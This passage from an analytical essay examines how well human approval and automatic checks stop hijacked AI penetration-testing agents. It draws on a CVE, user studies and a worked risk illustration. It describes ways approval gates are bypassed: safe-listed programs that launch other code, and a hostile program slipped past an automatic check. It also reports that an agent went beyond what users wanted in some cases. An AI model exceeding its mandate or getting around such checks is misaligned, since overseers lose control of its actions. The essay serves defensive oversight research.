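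Software that requires human approval only for risky commands needs a way to identify them. CAI's list of safe commands included the file search behind CVE-2026-25130. That search could start other programs, so an attacker's command could run without anyone seeing an approval request. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-25130* (2026) dates the disclosure to 30 January 2026, rates its severity 9.6 out of 10, and lists a fix in CAI's code.

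Removing one program from the safe list helps only until someone finds another on the list that can start programs, overwrite files or send data. Approval has to depend on the whole command and its likely effects rather than on the program's name.

Users also create this gap themselves. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules approve a whole programming language, which in practice allows almost anything. Claude Code's automatic mode ignores such broad rules.

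### How carefully people review requests

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported earlier. Most commands in a coding session are harmless and deserve approval, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they read plans more critically than permission requests. But they may reject a plan because they dislike the design, and a plan wouldn't necessarily reveal a hijack, since "Exploit the vulnerability on this page" would have been a reasonable plan for CAI.

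Anthropic also directly measured how often people catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 people for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 people (13.6%) rejected it. Participants rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

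People caught only six commands that the automatic check had allowed. Requiring both a person and the check to approve each command would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. The participants may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic was also using the results to argue for its own feature. On the other hand, a real attacker would probably disguise the command better.

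The automatic check may be a poor substitute for a human reviewer in penetration tests. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and Friendly Fire got a hostile program past it. Its default rules also treat searching for credentials and running outside code as dangerous, but penetration-testing agents often do both. Anthropic advises against using the check in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

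People's own accounts also suggest that their attention to permission requests is uneven. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. In that group, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time, but 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected agents when necessary.

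Some interviewees paid less attention when the agent ran in a sandbox. That makes sense for a coding agent that can damage only its own workspace. A penetration tester who relaxes for the same reason may overlook that the sandbox still has an open connection to the target and may hold the client's passwords.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers check an agent's actions more closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't. They may have used agents more, so the survey doesn't show that awareness makes people careless.

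Both surveys rely on self-reports, which probably overstate how careful people are. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 12 people and found that users often didn't notice their own lapses in oversight.

Supervision can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on websites designed to manipulate their choices, and in 14 of 16 tasks they were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent. But they also focused on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page. During a penetration test, a reviewer with the same narrow focus might check that a command is correct without asking why the target made it so easy to find.

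None of these studies concerns penetration testers, and nobody seems to have measured how often testers catch a hijacked agent's commands. Testers should be better than most developers at recognising a reverse shell, but they routinely see alarming commands, so a hostile one stands out less. Professional testers also had trouble telling decoys from real systems in the experiment that *Rouxii* cites.

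### Asking about fewer actions

The main objection to approval is that it defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, as Vervier argues about confirming logins. A practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". This is a good objection if the agent needs approval for every command, but a much weaker one if it needs approval only for actions that are rare in an ordinary test but useful to a hijacker, such as running a downloaded program or entering the client's password on a new domain.

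Anthropic's rule for which actions need review suits coding. Claude Code can read files and edit those in the project without a check, but most shell commands go to the automatic reviewer. A penetration-testing agent does nearly everything through the shell, so almost the whole test would go to review. A better rule would be based on which machine an action affects. For example, searching for passwords is part of the job on the target but a warning sign on the operator's machine.

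Pasquini and colleagues also think a person could approve each new skill (a reusable set of instructions that the agent loads in later tests), because the agent adds skills infrequently. They doubt that a person could approve everything the agent saves to memory, because it saves too often.

Software can enforce some of these rules reliably. A proxy outside the sandbox can hold any connection to a new address until a person approves it, however the agent worded the command. Downloaded programs are harder to control because there are many ways to run one from a shell. A model that sorts actions by risk will also make mistakes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a model sort tools by their descriptions, then simulated rules forbidding one category at a time. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked.

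Yan's main experiment also casts doubt on the idea that people review more carefully when they get fewer requests. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task.

| Who decided when to ask | Average number of requests | Share of out-of-task requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because the software asked about every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
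| A model | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| The participants, through rules they set beforehand | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The participants who set their own rules were the least protected, even though they received far fewer requests than those who approved every action. However, Yan put all the later recruits in the group that set rules instead of assigning them at random. The main reason for asking less often is that people's attention may fade after hundreds of requests, and a session of 18 actions is too short to test this.

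The following illustration uses invented numbers for a longer test. An agent runs 500 commands, one of which is hostile. Of the 500, 300 use programs on a safe list, and 12, including the hostile one, run downloaded code or log in to a new domain. The reviewer spends 30 seconds on each request. As a rough reading of Anthropic's experiment, suppose that reviewers catch 17% of hostile commands in the first 50 requests and 5% after that. If the hostile command is equally likely to come at any point, someone who reviews all 500 catches it with probability

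$$\frac{50 \times 0.17 + 450 \times 0.05}{500} = 0.062.$$

| Rule (illustration) | Requests | Reviewing time | Chance of catching the hostile command |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator carries out every step | 500 commands entered by hand | More than 4 hours | No data |
| A person approves every command | 500 | 4 hours 10 minutes | 6% |
| A person approves commands that are not on the safe list | 200 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 8%, or 0% if the hostile command is on the list |
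| A person approves downloaded code and logins to new domains | 12 | 6 minutes | 17%, if the software recognises the action |
| A person can only interrupt | 0 | As long as the operator watches | No data |

Cutting the number of requests from 500 to 12 nearly triples the chance of catching the hostile command, to 17%, which is still poor. The time saved may matter more, because a reviewer could spend five minutes on each of the 12 requests and finish in an hour, about a quarter of the time needed for 500 quick decisions.

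In five minutes, a reviewer can read the text that prompted the command or try a downloaded program in a disposable sandbox. The reviewer could also phone the client to ask whether an unfamiliar login service is theirs. A stranger or an intruder can't easily fake the client's answer, although the call wouldn't help if the client were the attacker. No published experiment has tested whether reviewers with this much time would catch more hijacks.
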